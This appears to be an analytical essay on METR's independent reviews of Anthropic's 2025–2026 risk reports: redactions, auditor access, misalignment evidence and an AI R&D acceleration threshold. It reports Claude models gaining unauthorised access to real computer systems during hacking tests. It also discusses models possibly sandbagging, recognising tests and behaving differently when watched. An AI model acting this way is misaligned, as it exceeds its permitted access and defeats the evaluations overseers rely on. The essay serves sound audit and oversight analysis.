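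The weakest evidence METR accepted was the checklist it had introduced a few months earlier, because the answers were a company's statements about itself. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2025), OpenAI's answers increased METR's confidence in the test results for GPT-5. A checklist can cover facts that an outside test would miss, such as whether training had pressured the model to hide its reasoning. But METR had to take many of Anthropic's answers on good faith, and acknowledged that its process would fail if a developer tried to game it.

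METR also ran no new tests for the review, but drew on its earlier measurements of how long a task Claude models can complete. An auditor at AAL-1 would normally test the system itself, so the review fell short of that level in this respect, although METR had unusually good access to internal documents.

METR describes agreeing on criteria with Anthropic only for redactions. Anthropic asked METR to judge the redactions' scope and justification, the balance between secrecy and transparency, and whether any redaction was material to a disagreement. METR found the redactions reasonable.

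An earlier draft of METR's review listed 17 minor issues and six significant ones. The final version listed nine minor and three significant issues, partly because Anthropic had corrected its report in response. Such comments improve a report, but they also mean that the reviewer judges a text it helped to shape. When METR (2026) reviewed a similar report on Claude Opus 4.6 in March, it read five passages missing from the public version, and Anthropic answered more than two dozen of its questions. Anthropic was still revising that report, so METR reviewed the drafts of 11 February and 3 March separately and explained how its two reviews differed. It also promised another update if the published text changed in a way that affected its opinion. METR (2026) made the same promise in May for a review of Anthropic's claims about automated research. The promise is a sensible precaution because a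 company could otherwise obtain a favourable opinion on one draft and publish another.

### Low risk without proof of alignment

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, is much longer, at 186 pages. Its longest argument concerns misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developer did not intend. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's reading of the report, notes that Anthropic raised its rating of this risk from "very low" to "low".

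*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) is METR's October assessment of the argument. The reviewers describe their work as relatively lightweight. They used only Anthropic's internal version of the report, so they could judge the company's reasoning but could not check its records. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or redacted any part of it, but did neither. After Anthropic commented, METR made minor changes that did not alter any conclusion.

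Anthropic claimed that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment was low as of July 2026, and METR's best guess was that this was correct. METR attributed the low risk mainly to the models' limited capabilities rather than to safeguards or alignment training. But it called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

#### How both findings can hold

A catastrophe of this kind requires several things to go wrong. In rough terms:

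risk = chance of serious misalignment × chance that the model could then cause a catastrophe × chance that safeguards fail to stop it

Suppose, with invented figures, that the evidence can't exclude a 30 percent chance of serious misalignment. If a misaligned model would have a 1 percent chance of being able to cause a catastrophe, and safeguards would fail half the time, the risk of catastrophe is 0.3 × 0.01 × 0.5, or 0.15 percent. This risk is fairly low even though nobody has shown that the model is aligned.

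The two findings therefore answer different criteria, one about the actual risk and the other about the developer's evidence. The first criterion is that "the covered models pose a low risk of catastrophic harm", and METR's best guess was that this was true. The second is that "the evidence is strong enough to rule out misalignment with confidence", and Anthropic did not meet it. Failing the second criterion doesn't mean that METR found the models to be misaligned.

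The criteria also require different levels of confidence. A best guess only has to be more plausible than the alternatives, but ruling something out requires evidence that would probably have revealed it if it were present. An audit report that combined both findings into a single "pass" or "fail" would mislead readers.

Anthropic makes separate claims about these questions. Its first claim is that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, roughly the ability to do serious harm unnoticed. Its third is that the models are very unlikely to have severe misalignment that affects their behaviour generally and that the company doesn't know about. METR's agreement about the risk seems to depend mostly on something like the first claim, while its criticism applies most directly to the third.

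#### Why the evidence on alignment fell short

Anthropic supports its third claim with four lines of evidence: its experience with earlier models, experiments in which staff designed training to produce misalignment, an analysis of how it trained the current models, and an alignment assessment of the finished models. Anthropic judges such misalignment "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely" based on each line of evidence alone, and "very unlikely" based on all four together.

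The four lines of evidence are convincing together only if they can fail separately. Suppose each would miss a misaligned model one time in three. All four would miss it one time in 81 if they fail independently, but one time in three if a single cause defeats them all. A model's ability to recognise tests could be such a cause, at least for the alignment assessment and the record of earlier models. Anthropic lists as a limitation that models may recognise tests more often than it believes.

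Evidence of limited capabilities also depends partly on alignment. In 2025, Anthropic argued that a misaligned model would gain little by pretending to be weak, because staff would then use it less. METR disagreed, since a model might hide its strength until a better opportunity arrived. In that case, misalignment could cause the same low scores that are supposed to show it would be harmless. An auditor who relies on limited capabilities therefore needs evidence that the models did their best in the tests.

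METR was also not confident that its methods would have detected a higher risk. This greatly affects how much a reader should trust the favourable finding. Suppose a reader is initially 80 percent confident that the risk is low, and a reviewer would report "low" in 95 percent of low-risk cases but also in 60 percent of high-risk cases. A favourable report would then raise the reader's confidence only to about 86 percent. If the reviewer would report "low" in just 10 percent of high-risk cases, the same report would raise it to about 97 percent.

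METR could compare the internal report with the public one. Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public report led METR to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Testers who try to get forbidden actions past a company's monitoring learn more about it than reviewers who read about it.

#### A finding with a short life

A finding based on limited capabilities may not hold for the next model. In the example, if the chance that a misaligned model could cause a catastrophe rose from 1 percent to 40 percent, the total risk would rise from 0.15 percent to 6 percent. The developer would then need to show that its models are aligned or that its safeguards work, and METR did not rely mainly on evidence of either.

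Anthropic has already had to change this part of its argument. In 2025, it claimed that Opus 4 was unreliable at complex tasks in general, but in 2026 it claimed only that models lacked strong covert capabilities. The newer claim can hold even for a model that is very good at ordinary work. Narrowing the claim may be a reasonable response to better models, but without a written limit, a developer can keep narrowing it to an ability that its latest model lacks.

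#### An incident that nobody had found

A claim about known misalignment also depends on how thoroughly the company has looked for it. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during tests of their hacking ability. The models had been told they were in a simulation, but an error had connected them to the internet. Anthropic found three of the cases by scanning about 141,000 transcripts with an AI agent. It found the fourth in August because it was collecting transcripts for METR and came across a set the scan had missed.

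The fourth incident took place in January 2026 and involved an early version of Opus 4.6, the model METR reviewed in March. Nobody knew about the incident at the time of the review, so the reviewers could have read every document Anthropic had on incidents and still have received an incomplete account.

Anthropic then widened its search to about 481 million transcripts. An initial scan flagged 9.2 million of them, which Claude reviewed, and the company found no other case of similar or greater severity. The wider search is much better evidence than the original one. But the company designed both stages and used its own model for the second, so an auditor should plant a few known incidents among the transcripts and check whether the search finds them.

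### The speed of AI research at Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated how much faster the company's models were improving than before. If AI speeds up the development of better AI, there is less time to notice a danger. Most of the METR staff involved judged that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

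*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes METR's assessment in detail. From 12 August to 29 October, Anthropic gave METR benchmark scores for unreleased models, internal training data and interviews with researchers. Anthropic could decline individual requests, but METR received more than it had expected. METR did not ask to use the unreleased models, so it relied on Anthropic's measurements of them.

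| Evidence | Figure | METR's treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Trend in an index that combines many benchmarks | 1.9 times the earlier rate, with an interval of 1.5 to 2.8 | Used, with a warning that other assumptions gave 1.1 to 2.9 |
| Staff polls on their own productivity | About 12 times faster | Treated as very loose evidence about a different question |
| Growth in computing used for training | Not given | Confidently rejected as the explanation |
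| Share of the speed-up due to AI | Roughly 80 percent | METR's subjective estimate, with substantial uncertainty |
| Redacted internal evidence | Secret | The source of most of what METR found informative |

METR was right to give the polls little weight. An employee who sets up experiments 12 times faster may still have to wait for a training run, and many of the extra experiments may lead nowhere. The benchmark trend is more relevant, but its interval covers only uncertainty in the models' scores, not the choice of which models to compare. METR said a true figure of 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised it.

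Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers speed up. METR could publish its main conclusions, disclose that there were redactions and explain which important evidence it could not discuss. Readers know what is missing but can't judge whether the evidence supports the figure of "about twice". METR said that readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal". Much of the secret evidence was also open to several interpretations, so another competent reviewer might have reached a different figure from it.

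#### What the threshold's wording did

Anthropic's policy contains an early-warning threshold for AI-accelerated progress. In the public version of its August report, the company acknowledged a significant speed-up from AI, but put it below a factor of two. Brinsa reports that Anthropic expressed less certainty in the private version. Its central estimate there was just below two, which it thought was more likely too high than too low, but it still considered a true figure above two plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

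This measurement is too imprecise to show whether the true value is above or below two. An auditor who had set a limit of two in advance should have recorded "could not determine". METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) takes a similar position, agreeing that catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low but considering it plausible that they had already crossed the early-warning threshold. Again, these findings are compatible, because an early warning is supposed to come before the danger.

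Five days after METR published, Anthropic announced in an amended securities filing that it had met the threshold. It based this conclusion on its expectations of future models and its overall rate of progress, "rather than on what we have observed from current models". The policy allowed this because the threshold applies if the speed-up is observed or expected.

The word "expected" let Anthropic warn of a doubling before it had proof, which is the purpose of an early warning. The drawback was that Anthropic could also declare the threshold met without settling whether its August statement had been right. It could say in August that it had not observed a doubling and in November that it expected one, and METR's doubts about July would remain unanswered.

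An expectation is also hard to audit. The auditor would need dated forecasts and evidence that senior staff believed them, and a company that preferred not to cross the threshold could avoid writing forecasts. It also becomes unclear when Anthropic must arrange its deeper outside review. That can depend on a particular model having crossed the threshold, and perhaps no model has if the company crossed it because of models that don't exist yet.

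The auditor could avoid most of these problems with two criteria. The first would cover observed progress and specify the index, the comparison period, and what happens when the interval includes the limit. It would also state whether the limit applies to all acceleration or only to the part caused by AI. On METR's rough figures, the overall pace is twice the old rate, but if AI accounts for 80 percent of the increase, AI alone would raise the pace to only 1.8 times the old rate. The second would cover expected progress and require a written forecast, every three months, of the date by which the company expects to reach the limit, and a later comparison with what happened.

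### What evaluators may see and publish

Six METR staff now have employee-like access under the terms in Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). Anthropic can no longer veto their reports, as it could with the October review, but it can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators, including the biosecurity group SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture, have less access and more limited rights to publish.

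In November, OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, four organisations that study or test AI models. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI may redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication. A delay can matter as much as a redaction, because if a report on a model's safeguards appears three months late, the company may already have replaced the model.

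Giving auditors greater access may not give the public more evidence. The October reviewers read one document and published their review without redactions. The November team saw far more, but most of its best evidence stayed secret. Reviewers with deeper access tend to rely on more sensitive facts, so their opinions may be better informed but have less published support. Heavy redaction isn't inevitable, though. In its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), a pilot assessment with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, METR stated that no redacted information was important to its conclusions except where the report noted it.

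In *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, Krywko quotes Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who has audited about 30 AI companies, as saying that a company that reserves the right to redact has "already lost the game in terms of safety". His claim goes too far, because publishing a weakness in a filter could help an attacker. Anthropic's chief executive has also ruled out redacting a finding merely because it is unfavourable. But a company can keep that promise and still remove the evidence that shows how unfavourable the finding is. Lilian Edwards, a law professor quoted in the same article, expects redactions to be a political and commercial question rather than a technical one.

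Chiodo also argues that auditors mainly need access to people, because an auditor with a million documents and nobody to explain them can't get anything done. METR's work supports his point. It used interviews in 2025 and again in November to find out what the company's figures meant.

Employee-like access can affect a model's answers. Krywko reports that researchers at Transluce kept the tasks the same but varied who the user appeared to be. Models tended to respond more cautiously when the user appeared to work for an AI company. The effects were small on average, but an embedded evaluator should still run some tests from an ordinary customer's account.

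In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026), who worked on an investigation METR published in August, objects to these reviews on more basic grounds, because she thinks companies' claims about losing control of AI are too imprecise to verify. She would rather have outsiders investigate the major questions as scientists would and publish as much of their evidence as possible. Other companies could then copy methods that work, outside scientists could join the debate, and everyone could see which evaluators were good.

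Cotra is probably right about misalignment, where a reviewer has to judge an argument without an accepted test. Her objection is weaker for claims an auditor can already verify, such as who can copy the weights. Investigators would need criteria too, at least for deciding which result would count against a hypothesis. A company that redacts most of the evidence can frustrate an open-ended investigation as easily as an audit.

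### The criteria the reviewers did not name

METR's reasoning implies at least nine criteria. The right-hand column lists what an auditor would have to decide before using each one.

| Unstated criterion | Where it mattered | What the auditor would have to specify |
|---|---|---|
| The model can't cause a catastrophe unnoticed | Reviews of October 2025 and October 2026 | The ability that would void the finding, and the test for it |
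| The evidence would probably look different if the claim were false | Rejection of the argument about tricks in 2025; the finding on misalignment in 2026 | How often each test may miss a misaligned model |
| A flaw counts as critical only if it would change the main conclusion | 2025 review | The boundary between "low" and "very low" |
| The company's written answers stand unless something contradicts them | GPT-5 checklist; 2025 review | Which answers need confirmation from original records |
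| A finding extends to closely related models | Opus 4.1 in 2025 | The largest difference in training or ability allowed |
| The opinion applies to one dated version of the company's report | Reviews of March and May 2026 | Which changes require a new opinion |
| The company has searched all its relevant records | The missed transcripts of 2026 | Which systems to search, and an outside check of the search |
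| An estimate too close to a limit to separate from it is not "below" it | The 1.97 figure in November 2026 | The index, the comparison period and the treatment of uncertainty |
| Secret evidence may support a published conclusion if readers know that it does | November 2026 assessment | How much of the decisive evidence may stay secret before the auditor must qualify the conclusion |
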